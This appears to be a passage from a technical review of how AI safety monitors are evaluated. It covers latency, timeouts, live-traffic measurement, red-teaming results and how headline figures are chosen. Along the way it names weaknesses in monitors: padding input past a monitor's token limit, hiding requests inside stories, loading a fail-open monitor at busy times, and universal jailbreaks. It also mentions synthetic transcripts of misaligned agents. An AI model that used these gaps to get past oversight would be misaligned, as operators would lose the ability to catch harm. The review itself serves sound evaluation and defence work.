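A monitor that checks prompts affects only the time to first token. If the model starts after the check, the check adds its full duration. The operator can also start both at once and hold back the answer until the verdict arrives. Suppose the model needs 100 milliseconds to produce its first token. A 41-millisecond check then adds no delay, while a 326-millisecond check adds 226 milliseconds. Starting both at once is safe only if the model can do no harm before the verdict. An agent might send an email before then, so Pal and colleagues require the check to finish before the agent starts.

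A monitor that needs the complete answer can delay the first token the user sees by much more than its own computing time. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Qwen3 model with eight billion parameters took 19.32 seconds to generate a 1,024-token answer without a monitor. If a service withheld this answer until a monitor had checked all of it, the user would see nothing for more than 19 seconds, even if the check took only 20 milliseconds.

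Checking the answer in chunks shortens this wait. SentGuard, for example, one of the guard models in Wei and colleagues' comparison, can check an answer after each sentence. The total delay depends on whether the model pauses during each check or continues writing. Let *k* be the number of chunks, *g* the time the model needs to write one chunk, and *c* the time for one check. If the model waits for every check, the answer takes

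total time = *k* × (*g* + *c*).

If the model writes the next chunk while the monitor checks the last one, the slower of the two activities sets the pace:

total time = *g* + (*k* − 1) × max(*g*, *c*) + *c*.

In both cases the user sees a chunk only after its check. For an answer of 160 tokens in 16 chunks, with 36 milliseconds per check, the times are:

| Model speed | No monitor | Model waits for every check | Writing and checking overlap |
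|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens a second | 3.20 s | 3.78 s | 3.24 s |
| 400 tokens a second | 0.40 s | 0.98 s | 0.60 s |

The delay a monitor adds depends on the ratio *c* / *g*, where *c* is the time a check takes and *g* is the time the model needs to write the tokens being checked. At 50 tokens a second, a chunk of ten tokens takes 200 milliseconds to write, so a 36-millisecond check gives a ratio of 0.18. If the model waits for every check, the answer takes 18% longer. If writing and checking overlap, only the last check adds time. At 400 tokens a second, a chunk takes 25 milliseconds and the ratio is 1.44. The monitor cannot keep up at that speed, and even with overlapping checks the user receives at most about 278 tokens a second. A monitor that causes almost no delay with a slow model may therefore slow a faster one.

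Larger chunks mean fewer checks but a longer wait for the first text. At 50 tokens a second, the first text appears after 236 milliseconds with ten-token chunks and 836 milliseconds with 40-token chunks. If the model waits for every check, the larger chunks reduce the total time from 3.78 to 3.34 seconds.

These formulas assume that every check takes equally long and that the monitor has its own hardware. A guard model that rereads the whole answer at each check may become slower as the answer grows. If it shares a processor with the main model, checks that run while the main model writes may also slow the writing. Overlapping the two shortens the delay but doesn't reduce computation, so a figure for computation, such as the one Anthropic gives for its classifiers, can't replace a measurement of delay.

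Some services show text immediately and stop the answer if the monitor raises an alarm. The monitor then adds no delay, but users may see harmful text before the alarm. In the example where the model writes 400 tokens a second, the monitor falls further behind with each chunk. It finishes checking the eighth chunk 113 milliseconds after the model has written it, and by then the model has written about 45 more tokens.

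Wei and colleagues' monitor, ADTGuard, checks every token before releasing it. Like a probe, it reads the main model's activations. On one Nvidia A800 processor, it increased the time to generate a 1,024-token answer from 19.32 to 21.71 seconds. It added an average of 2.33 milliseconds per token to the about 18.9 milliseconds needed to generate one, a ratio of 0.12. The added time per token hardly changed when prompt length varied from 128 to 2,048 tokens.

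The average covers so many tokens that an extra 100 milliseconds before the first one would raise it by less than 0.1 milliseconds, so it is almost useless for judging the time to first token. ADTGuard also does some work once for the whole prompt before the answer begins, so the delay before the first token and the average delay per token need separate measurements. Wei and colleagues processed one request at a time, so the test doesn't show how the monitor behaves when many users share the processor.

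Checking more often also gives a monitor more opportunities for false alarms. Wei and colleagues tested this on 467 harmless and 533 harmful stored answers. They counted an answer as flagged if any token set off an alarm, so a late alarm counted as much as an early one, as it does in an ordinary AUC. They first trained ADTGuard to treat every token of a harmful answer as harmful, including innocent opening words. This version missed 10 harmful answers but flagged 137 harmless ones (29%). When they trained it to account for where the harm seemed to begin, false alarms fell to 38 (8%), but missed harmful answers rose to 31. An FPR measured on complete answers may therefore greatly understate the false alarms from a monitor that checks every token.

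### How time limits affect detection

Operators often limit how much text a monitor reads, since longer inputs take longer to process, but the monitor then misses any harmful text beyond the limit. Wei and colleagues compared ADTGuard with SIREN, an earlier monitor that also reads internal activations, and gave SIREN at most 512 tokens of prompt and answer together. Some test sets allowed answers of up to 2,048 tokens, so SIREN could not detect anything harmful that came after its limit. An attacker who knows the limit could put a long harmless passage before the harmful part.

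The monitor at Uber accepts at most 4,096 tokens. In a sample of 23,738 production inputs, 2.1% were longer, and the system rejects such inputs before the guard model reads them. This keeps a few long inputs from slowing down other checks. It also lowers the published times, because they exclude the inputs that would take longest. Passing these inputs to the agent unchecked would miss any harm in them, and refusing them all would produce a false alarm for every harmless one.

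In AgenticRV, the operator sets a deadline for each monitor and decides what happens if no verdict arrives in time. The system allows the action under a fail-open policy and blocks it, where it can, under a fail-closed policy. A verdict that arrives after the decision can't change it, but the operator may still use the verdict for a later response.

Developers usually measure the TPR without a deadline, so every check in the test finishes. If *q* is the share of harmful items whose check times out, a fail-open policy gives

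TPR in use = (1 − *q*) × TPR without a deadline.

A monitor with a TPR of 90% would detect about 88% of harmful items if 2% of them timed out. This is a small loss, but harmful items may time out much more often than items overall. They may be unusually long, for example because the attacker has hidden the request in a story. If 20% of harmful items time out, the TPR falls to 72%. With only 100 harmful exchanges in a million, the overall timeout rate would hardly change, so the operator would have to send labelled harmful prompts through the running system to discover the loss.

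A fail-closed policy prevents this loss but causes more false alarms. In the earlier example with an FPR of 1%, the monitor wrongly flags about 10,000 harmless exchanges a day. If 2% of checks time out and the system blocks those exchanges, the number rises to about 30,000. The effect is greater on long agent tasks. With 50 independent checks, each with a 2% chance of timing out, 64% of harmless tasks would have at least one action blocked.

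A longer deadline reduces timeouts but makes users wait longer for the slowest checks. The right deadline also depends on load, because a monitor that almost never times out at night may do so regularly during busy hours. Under a fail-open policy, detection is therefore worst when traffic is heaviest. An attacker could exploit this by choosing a busy time or by sending many requests to slow the monitor down.

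## Measuring a monitor on live traffic

Operators can use live traffic to measure how often a monitor raises an alarm and how long it makes users wait, but not which alarms are right or how much harm the monitor misses, because real exchanges have no labels. They can introduce a monitor in stages, from replaying old conversations to blocking new ones, and learn something different at each stage.

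### From replay to full enforcement

A developer who replays logged traffic can try many thresholds on the same data and read the flagged conversations before the monitor affects any user. But the stored answers may come from an older model, and testing a probe usually means running the conversations through the current model again to get its activations. A replay also can't show how users would have reacted to being blocked.

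Developers can use replays to search for harm that earlier checks missed and correct the record, but often too late to prevent the harm. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a two-stage search in which Anthropic selected 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9% of the total, for closer review. One incident happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August.

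A shadow deployment runs a monitor on current traffic, with the current model and under real load, but without acting on its alarms. Users notice nothing, so neither legitimate users nor attackers change their behaviour. However, the deployment doesn't test the last step, from the alarm to the block. *Constitutional Classifiers*, the 2025 study of Anthropic's first classifiers by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, reports that a fault in this step let testers receive up to 128 more tokens of an answer after the classifier had flagged it. A shadow deployment would have recorded these alarms as correct and missed the fault.

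With partial enforcement, alarms take effect for only some users, for example a random 5%. The operator can check whether these users rephrase their requests, complain or leave more often than everyone else. At an FPR of 1%, the invented monitor would wrongly block about 500 exchanges a day in this group, compared with about 10,000 under full enforcement. The group would contain only about five harmful exchanges a day, so the operator would learn little about detection from the comparison.

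Under full enforcement, all users encounter the monitor, and attackers can start looking for ways around it. Blocking a prompt before the model answers also removes evidence of whether the model would have refused anyway. Keeping a small random group in shadow mode would preserve this evidence, but would let through harm that the monitor could have stopped.

### What an operator can measure without labels

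An operator can read the flag rate directly from the logs. It combines true and false alarms:

flag rate = *b* × TPR + (1 − *b*) × FPR,

where *b* is the base rate. The invented monitor flags 10,049 of a million exchanges a day, a rate of about 1.005%, while its FPR is 1%. When harm is this rare, the flag rate is in practice an upper limit on the FPR. It says nothing about the TPR, because a monitor that flagged 10,049 harmless exchanges and no harmful ones would have the same flag rate.

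To measure precision, people have to review flagged exchanges. A random sample of 1,000 exchanges flagged by the invented monitor would contain about five harmful ones, and reviewing the sample would take 33 hours at two minutes per exchange. By chance, the sample could easily contain one to ten harmful exchanges, so the estimated precision could range from 0.1% to 1%. At the stricter threshold, with an FPR of 0.05%, the monitor flags only about 550 exchanges a day, and reviewers could read all of them in about 18 hours.

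The TPR is much harder to measure because it also depends on the harmful exchanges that the monitor did not flag. The invented monitor misses 50 harmful exchanges a day, among about 990,000 unflagged exchanges. A random review of 1,000 unflagged exchanges would find an average of 0.05 harmful ones, so about 95 out of 100 such reviews would find none.

If the reviewers find nothing, the missed share could still be up to about 0.3%, or nearly 3,000 harmful exchanges a day, so the TPR could be anywhere from under 2% to 100%. If they find one, scaling up would give an estimate of about 990 missed exchanges and a TPR of about 5%, a tenth of the true value. To find ten on average, they would have to read about 198,000 exchanges, which would take 6,600 hours.

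### Looking for missed harm

Reviewers can find more missed harm by focusing on unflagged exchanges with high scores. Suppose the invented monitor's scores for harmful and harmless exchanges follow bell curves of equal spread, as in the middle case of the earlier model. The 10,000 exchanges just below the threshold then contain about 11 of the 50 harmful exchanges the monitor missed. Reviewers who checked 1,000 of these 10,000 would find about one harmful exchange, roughly 20 times as many as they would find in 1,000 unflagged exchanges picked at random.

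The other 39 have lower scores and are spread over about 980,000 exchanges. If the operator ignored them, the estimated TPR would be 50 out of 61, or 82%, instead of 50%. To avoid this bias, the operator can divide the unflagged traffic into score bands, review some exchanges from each, and scale up the results:

estimated missed harm = sum over all bands of *N* × *k* / *n*,

where *N* is the number of exchanges in a band, *n* the number reviewed and *k* the number found to be harmful. This estimate is right on average but very unstable. If the reviewers read 1,000 exchanges from the lowest band and found a single harmful one, it would count as 980.

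To avoid searching live traffic for harmful prompts, the operator can send labelled ones through the running system and count how many raise an alarm. With 200 independent prompts and a true positive rate near 50%, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way. The result also reflects alarms missed because of timeouts and faults in the software around the monitor. But like any synthetic test, this one is biased towards harms that its designers thought of.

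User reports are easy to collect, but they reveal some errors much more often than others. Someone whose request was wrongly blocked may complain, while someone who has obtained dangerous information has no reason to report it. Reports are more useful when the harm has a victim who notices it, such as someone whose hijacked agent has sent emails from their account, though even then they mostly reveal harm that is easy to see.

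A second monitor can also search the traffic for harmful exchanges the first one missed. Suppose it catches 40 exchanges that reviewers confirm are harmful, and the first monitor had flagged 20 of them. If the two monitors make independent mistakes, the first monitor's TPR is about 20 out of 40, or 50%. But monitors often catch the same obvious cases, which makes the estimate too high. If the first had flagged 35 of the 40, its estimated TPR would be 88%, even if it had caught only 50 of the 100 harmful exchanges in the traffic.

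This bias should be smaller if the two monitors work differently. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on exchanges from adversarial tests, the scores of a probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers. A probe and a guard model may therefore make a better pair than two guard models, although the pair would still miss harm that neither had learned to recognise.

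Operators can also use people to correct an automatic judge. Glide's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a software guide, simulates weekly batches of conversations in which an automatic judge labels every conversation for false statements and people review a random sample. In its simplest form, this method (prediction-powered estimation) calculates

corrected rate = judge's rate on all items + (people's rate − judge's rate) on the reviewed sample.

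Correcting the judge's rate with a sample that people also check works well for common faults. If the judge finds false statements in 10% of all conversations, and people find them in 12% of the sample where the judge found 9%, adding the 3-point difference gives a corrected rate of 13%. For harm as rare as one exchange in 10,000, a small sample will usually contain no harmful exchanges, so checking it can reveal some of the judge's false alarms but none of its misses.

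### A sample of 5,000 conversations

Anthropic has published two studies of classifiers that block information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the first, Sharma and colleagues chose thresholds that caught as many jailbreaks as possible without exceeding set false-alarm limits on two public collections, WildChat and OR-Bench (harmless prompts that look suspicious). They then tested classifiers for chemical weapons on the 5,000 Claude.ai conversations mentioned earlier. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

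If the classifiers blocked 19 conversations that would otherwise have continued, the true rate plausibly lies between 0.23% and 0.59%, or 2,300 to 5,900 extra refusals per million conversations. The sample is large enough to show that the classifiers don't refuse several percent of ordinary conversations, but the top of the range is still about 2.6 times the bottom.

In its announcement of the study, Anthropic says the increase was not statistically significant. This is plausible if the researchers treated the refusal rates with and without classifiers as coming from separate samples. Assuming a 1% refusal rate without classifiers, the 95% confidence interval for the increase would then run from just below zero to about 0.8 percentage points. But if the researchers used the same model answers for both rates, the classifiers could only add refusals, and all 19 conversations were extra refusals.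 In that case the increase would be real, though its size would still be uncertain.

The average also hides large differences between users. Sharma and colleagues tested the same classifiers on 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry. The model itself refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase on Claude.ai. The FPR was 1.5% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam collection, and 26% on those from GPQA, which are much harder. Professional chemists could therefore face frequent refusals even when the increase across all traffic is small.

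### A month of shadow deployment

In the second study, published in January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. The first was a new version of the earlier design, with separate classifiers for prompts and answers. The second used one classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. The third added a smaller classifier to screen exchanges first, so the larger one checked only suspicious ones. The fourth was the production system, which uses a probe for that first check.

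| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Refusal rate on production traffic | Serious vulnerabilities found | Red-teaming queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The researchers set the thresholds of the first two systems so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat. On production traffic, the two systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. Both rates were below the target, which favoured the operator, unlike the results of the earlier tests with thresholds set on curated prompts, but one was still almost twice the other.

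The fourth system ran for a month in shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study gives the flag rate, 0.05%, but not the number of exchanges. If there were a million, the sampling error would be only about 0.004 percentage points either way. More importantly, the study reports no review of the flagged exchanges, so readers can't calculate the system's precision.

The abstract calls the 0.05% a refusal rate, and so does the conference version of the study, although a monitor in shadow deployment doesn't refuse anything. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for a wider audience, calls it the refusal rate "on harmless queries". That would be an FPR, which can't be calculated without labels. The FPR can't be noticeably higher than the flag rate, however, so the description doesn't make the system look better than it is. If half the flags were correct,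 the FPR would be about 0.025%.

Anthropic also calls the result an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38-point increase. This comparison is much weaker because the first study measured extra refusals in a sample of conversations, while the second measured the share of queries flagged. If a conversation contained eight queries, each with an independent 0.05% chance of a flag, about 0.4% of conversations would contain at least one flag. The two studies also used different classifiers and protected different models.

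The refusal rate was 0.073% for Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design and 0.050% for the final system, a drop of about 32%. The two systems in between had lower refusal rates than the final one. Even this comparison is imperfect, because one caption gives the measurement period as the first week after deployment, whereas the main text gives a month for the final system.

The 40-fold reduction in compute claimed in the abstract is measured against the exchange classifier, which used the most compute of any system in the study and 50% more than the separate classifiers. The final system uses about 29 times less compute than the separate classifiers and about eight times less than the two classifiers in sequence. Some of the reduction came from newer models and faster software. Even without a first check, the updated large classifier used a third as much compute as the original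 exchange classifier.

The compute the system needs also depends on how much traffic reaches the second stage, a larger classifier. The probe passed on about 5.5% of production traffic, a share the researchers could measure only in live use. In a test set with many suspicious exchanges, the larger classifier would run far more often, and the system would appear to need much more compute.

### Red-teaming as evidence about missed attacks

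The shadow deployment could not show how many attacks the system missed, so Cunningham and colleagues relied on red-teaming, in which people try to break the system. The researchers offered up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer most or all of a set of forbidden questions.

A vulnerability counted as serious when one method got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gives. Testers found one such vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, after an estimated 1,736 hours of work. No method got answers to all eight questions at that level of detail.

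This is useful evidence that the final system is hard to break, but the comparison with the older design is uncertain. One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is about 0.005 per thousand, compared with 0.019 for the older design's separate classifiers. If both systems were equally vulnerable, there would be about a 15% chance that at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities found in the two tests would be in the final system. Attempts by the same tester are also not independent. The payments and half of the questions changed between campaigns, and later testers had more information about the grading.

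The discovery rate also differs from a miss rate because it counts failures per attempt by people who are still looking for a method. An attacker who has found a working method can reuse it, and someone else may publish it. The rate is therefore better for comparing the effort needed to break different systems than for estimating how much harmful traffic gets through.

In the first study, the evidence on missed attacks came largely from a different system than the evidence on refusals. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues gave to red-teamers refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, and no tester found a universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 estimated hours. The later classifiers, which increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, were tested on 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts and reduced their success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Because the later classifiers refused much less traffic than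 the prototype, they may not resist human attackers as well.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a demonstration of its classifiers to the public for a week. For the first five days, no participant got answers to all eight questions. Four then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The 339 participants who got an answer to at least one question spent an estimated 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Participants received feedback from an automatic grader on whether each answer was detailed enough, which real attackers would not get. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in live use an operator could respond to new attacks.

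### Monitors that review agents afterwards

Detecting misbehaviour by a company's internal AI agents involves similar problems, but the monitor usually reads a transcript after the agent has acted. According to GovAI, OpenAI and Anthropic test these monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts containing harmful actions that a misaligned agent might take. GovAI concludes that outsiders can't judge the overall effectiveness of either company's monitoring from the published results.

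OpenAI also reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have independently flagged. This is a second-monitor test, with employees as the second monitor. As GovAI points out, it reveals little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. The monitor could then flag everything they flag and still miss every subtle case.

For Anthropic, the main gap in the published figures is the one mentioned earlier, between the monitor's flag and the human reviewer. The chance that a harmful transcript leads to a response is the product of several shares:

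overall detection = share monitored × share flagged × share that passes the filters × share that reviewers escalate.

Each share after the first applies only to transcripts that passed the previous step. If a company monitored 95% of transcripts, its monitor flagged 90% of the synthetic attacks among them, half of the flagged transcripts went to reviewers, and the reviewers escalated 80% of those, overall detection would be about 34%. A report that gave only the 90% figure would be accurate but would greatly overstate the protection.

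GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of outputs they monitor for each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach reviewers, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay between an attack and its detection. It also recommends that companies make synthetic attacks resemble real ones. This is the hardest recommendation to check, since nobody has many confirmed examples of real attacks by misaligned agents to compare the synthetic ones with.

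People review very few of the transcripts that monitors flag. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 internal transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and that people review about 50 of them. They infer from OpenAI's figures that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its coding agents' transcripts reach further review.

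Automatic filters and AI summaries help to select Anthropic's 50 transcripts, so these probably include a higher share of serious cases than the rest of the week's 100,000 flags. The share of real cases among the 50 may show how well the filters work, but it can't be applied to all 100,000. Even if the 50 were a random sample, finding no real misbehaviour among them would rule out only a precision above about 6%, so up to 6,000 of the week's flags could still be correct.

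### False alarms from repeated checks

Once a monitor is running, the operator may check every day whether its flag rate or its inputs have changed. These checks cause false alarms of their own, which add up in the same way as false alarms within one agent task. If a daily statistical test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the results are independent, the chance of at least one in 30 days is 79%. An operator who runs such a test separately for each of 20 languages would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm on any given day.

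Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, tested this with drift detectors, programs that compare new data with older reference data. He used census records instead of a safety monitor's traffic. He drew 30 daily batches from the same population, so every alarm was false. He repeated each test with five random seeds.

One common measure, the population stability index (PSI), sorts the values of each feature into ten ranges and compares how many fall into each. With 50 records a day, it raised an alarm on all 30 days; with 100 records, on 29 days; with 150, on about 12; and with 200, on fewer than two. Fifty records leave only about five in each range, so the counts vary greatly by chance, but the usual alarm limit of 0.2 doesn't adjust for batch size. An operator who applied PSI to a small group of users might therefore get false warnings almost daily.

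The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which allows for batch size, raised an alarm on an average of at most 0.4 days out of 30. Another detector, MMD, also raised very few false alarms, but it detected almost none of the changes that Singh introduced in a second experiment.

The usual way to limit false alarms from repeated tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. With 20 languages and a total of 5% a day, each test is allowed a 0.25% chance. Singh writes that the correction greatly reduced false alarms, but his detailed results are the same with and without it. He also used a limit of about 0.007 for 14 features, when the correction gives about 0.0036 (0.05 divided by 14). The experiment is good evidence about PSI in small batches, but these problems mean it isn't good evidence about the correction.

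The correction also makes real changes harder to detect. Suppose one language accounts for 5% of the invented monitor's traffic and produces about 27 flags a day at the stricter threshold. The correction would raise the limit above which a day's count triggers a warning from about 37 to about 43. If a new kind of attack raised the daily average to 41, the uncorrected test would usually give a warning on the first day, while the corrected test would miss the change that day more often than not.

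## How results are selected and combined into headline figures

An evaluation usually produces many more results than fit in an abstract or an advertisement. In their study of Gemini monitors, Kramár and colleagues trained each probe 100 times and published 144 error rates, for 16 monitors on nine datasets. To reduce such results to one headline figure, a developer has to choose the test data, a version of the monitor, a threshold, a unit of counting, a way of averaging and a competitor for comparison. Each choice can be sound and still make a monitor look better than it is.

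### Choosing the test data

A headline figure from a single dataset is fair if the dataset resembles the monitor's intended use and the developer chose it before seeing the results. It overstates the monitor's performance if the developer picked the dataset with the best result, or if the test items closely resemble the training items.

A monitor can score much higher when its test items resemble its training items. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested monitors that read the activations of 15 open language models to detect harmful requests. On new prompts from the same sources as the training data, these monitors had AUCs of at least 0.998. On 2,248 reworded prompts, in which a harmful request might come with a respectable justification and a harmless one might contain a violent word, the median AUC of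 one published monitor, Latent Guard, was 0.62. A headline figure of 0.998 would be correct, but a buyer could learn almost nothing from it about performance on disguised requests.

Kramár and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on several kinds of prompt that the probes had not seen in training, including very long prompts and jailbreaks. The table shows the errors of the probe they selected for further experiments and of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to act as a monitor:

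| Test data | Error counted | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | False alarms | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts | False alarms | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions that resemble attacks | False alarms | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Harmless security conversations that resemble attacks | False alarms | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| Short attacks | Misses | 8.58% | 8.58% |
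| Long attacks | Misses | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation | Misses | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Attacks with known jailbreak techniques | Misses | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Adaptive red-teaming | Misses | 42.46% | 20.65% |
| Published test error | Weighted total | 2.64% | 2.04% |

For the adaptive red-teaming set, Gemini 2.5 Pro hid each short attack in a story. It wrote each story once instead of revising it after failed attempts, because revision had not worked better than trying again. The probe missed 42.46% of these prompts but only 2.41% of those with known jailbreak techniques. An advertisement could therefore truthfully claim that the probe catches 97.6% of jailbreaks without mentioning its main weakness.

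### The best of many attempts

Probes trained on the same data can differ because training starts from random values set by a seed. Developers can reasonably train many versions and keep the best, provided they choose it using validation data (examples set aside for such decisions) and measure its performance on other data.

If researchers choose the best version of a monitor by its score on the test data, that score partly reflects luck. Suppose 100 versions are equally good, each with a true positive rate of 70%, and chance alone makes their test results vary with a standard deviation of three percentage points. On average, the best of them would score about 77.5% on the test but only 70% on new data. The published seeds of the jailbreak detector MTK ranked first or second among about 50, so their scores may be inflated in the same way.

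Kramár and colleagues used validation data to choose the best of 100 seeds. For one type of probe, the seed with the median validation result had a test error of 7.6%, and the chosen seed had 4.5%. The seed that did best on the test data had 2.2%, so choosing on the test data would have halved the published error. For the selected probe, all three figures were between 2.2% and 2.7%. Averaged over all types, choosing a seed on validation data lowered the test error by 0.8 percentage points, though in one case the error rose slightly.

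A figure for the best of 100 seeds describes the probe the developer kept. It is the right figure for a service that uses that probe, but someone who trains the same design once should expect a somewhat worse result.

The researchers also searched for better designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the highest-scoring versions. It tried about 2,500 designs. The researchers attribute much of the early improvement to lucky random seeds, and the final designs improved less on the test data than the search had suggested. The search also used some long prompts, a type the study otherwise kept for testing, so the final design's test error of 2.53% is less independent than the other results. However, the same design also did well with another model and other data.

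### Choosing the threshold

A threshold chosen on the test data can likewise produce a result that no operator would achieve. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds on validation data that deliberately differed from the test data. None of the ordinary validation prompts were coding requests, while all of the short ordinary test prompts were. This makes the results more credible, because an operator's traffic also differs from the data used to set the threshold.

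The researchers were less strict with the combination of probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash, where they tried a range of thresholds and took the lowest error from the test results. They consider this harmless because they varied only one parameter and the margins of uncertainty are much wider than the likely effect. Even so, the combination's lead over the probe or Gemini alone is weaker evidence than it would be if the threshold had been fixed in advance.

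### A weighted total of 2.64%

Kramár and colleagues compare monitors by a single number that weights false alarms on ordinary prompts at 50, misses at 5, and false alarms on harmless prompts that resemble attacks at 2. They explain that attacks are very rare in real use (the paper says "true negatives" are rare, evidently a slip) and that the monitor should almost never flag ordinary prompts. They accept occasional false alarms on security questions that look like attacks.

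The printed formula applies these weights to every dataset separately. The two ordinary sets then count 50 each, the two sets that resemble attacks 2 each, and the five attack sets 5 each. For the selected probe this gives 4.2%, well above the published 2.64%. A different calculation comes much closer:

test error = (50 × *O* + 2 × *L* + 5 × *M*) / 57,

where *O* is the average FPR on the two ordinary sets, *L* the average FPR on the two sets that resemble attacks, and *M* the average share of missed attacks in the other five. With *O* = 0.965%, *L* = 9.095% and *M* = 16.546%, the result is 2.62%. The same calculation reproduces the published totals of all 16 monitors to within rounding, so the researchers almost certainly averaged within these three groups first. However, the paper never describes this step, and an appendix on error margins only mentions "test groups". The step affects the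 ranking as well as the total. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the second-lowest published error, but it would come fourth under the printed formula.

With these weights, a monitor that never raised an alarm would have a test error of 8.8%, because *M* would be 100% and there would be no false alarms. One of the older probe designs had 8.63%, only slightly better than never raising an alarm. The selected probe's test error of 2.64% therefore doesn't mean that it is wrong in 2.64% of cases. If it had missed every prompt in the adaptive red-teaming set, its test error would have risen only to about 3.65%.

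A few false alarms can therefore outweigh many misses. In the study, which used 812 ordinary long prompts and 431 red-teaming prompts, one more false alarm on a long prompt adds about as much to the total as 13 more misses on red-teaming prompts.

The weights may still be right for a particular service, and a reader can check this by converting rates into numbers of cases. In the earlier example, 100 of the million daily exchanges are harmful, so one percentage point of FPR means about 10,000 false alarms, and one percentage point of misses means one missed harmful exchange. Because the formula gives FPR ten times the weight of the miss rate, one miss counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms. If harmful exchanges were ten times as common, one miss would count as much as only about 100 false alarms under the same weights.

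The researchers changed the weights once. They had first given misses a weight of 1, found that the resulting thresholds let through far too many attacks, and raised it to 5. To their credit, they published both sets of results:

| Monitor | Test error, misses weighted 1 | Test error, misses weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected type of probe | 0.88% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.94% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.32% | 2.04% |

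With the lower weight, the probe has a much smaller test error and beats both language models, but at that threshold it misses 69.6% of the red-teaming prompts instead of 42.5%. With the higher weight, both language models beat every probe. One figure caption still says the new probes outperform language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, which fits the earlier weights. The introduction describes the best probes as comparable to Flash and Pro, which fits the final results better.

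### Steps, runs, tokens and answers

False alarms add up over a run, as in Gao's example of a task with ten checks. Even with an FPR of only 0.1% per step and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless run of 200 steps is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

Keeping the false positive rate per run at 1% would require a rate per step of about 0.005%. In practice, one unusual feature of a task often causes several false alarms in the same run, so fewer runs are affected than the formula predicts. The rate per step shows how often an agent has to pause, and the rate per run shows how many tasks the monitor disturbs.

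*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that scores each action an agent proposes and can stop it before it takes effect. The paper counts a run as flagged if the monitor intervenes at any step, so it sets the threshold using the highest score in each safe calibration run instead of the scores of single steps. The resulting false positive rate is per run, but it applies only to runs of similar length to the calibration runs, because a longer run gives the monitor more chances to flag a safe action by mistake.

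DreamGuard wrongly interrupted 3.7% of safe runs in SafetyDrift, the collection that also supplied its training and calibration runs. With the same thresholds, it interrupted 9.8%, 13.6% and 29.4% of safe runs in three other collections. The 3.7% may be based on as few as 27 safe runs, since the false-alarm rates published for SafetyDrift are all multiples of 1/27. If so, it represents a single false alarm, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 19%.

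Counting any flag in an unsafe run as a detection also raises the TPR, even if the flag was unrelated to the harm. A monitor that flagged 5% of steps at random would flag at least one step in 64% of 20-step runs, whether the runs were safe or unsafe. Lin and colleagues tested a version of DreamGuard without its first stage of training. On one collection, it intervened in every unsafe run, and in 63% of them it intervened before the first harmful action, compared with 34.8% for the full version. But it also interrupted 92% of the safe runs, so its early interventions are not evidence that it could predict harm.

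In their introduction, Lin and colleagues highlight early intervention in 96.3% of unsafe runs on SafetyDrift, where danger builds up over several steps. They also report an average delay of 25 milliseconds per call, which comes to about five seconds over a 200-step run.

A monitor that scores an answer while the model writes it can be tested on individual tokens or on whole answers. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a probe from the Chinese company Ant Group that updates its scores after every token. An operator can use it to judge the finished answer or to find where harm begins. An AUC measures how well the probe ranks either whole answers or individual tokens, and the two figures are not interchangeable. If a test pools the tokens from all answers, an answer of 2,000 tokens also counts 40 times as much as one of 50 tokens.

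The team at Ant Group weighted the tokens in training so that long answers would not dominate. Most datasets label only whole answers, so the team also built SingStreamBench, which tests whether a monitor avoids flagging a harmless opening and promptly flags harm when it appears.

### Averages and percentiles

*SingProbe Technical Report* summarizes each monitor's effectiveness as the average of two F1 scores, one for prompts and one for answers. This is reasonable for an operator who needs both kinds of check equally. But a monitor that scores 0.98 on prompts and 0.72 on answers has the same average as one that scores 0.85 on both, even though the second is better for an operator who checks only answers.

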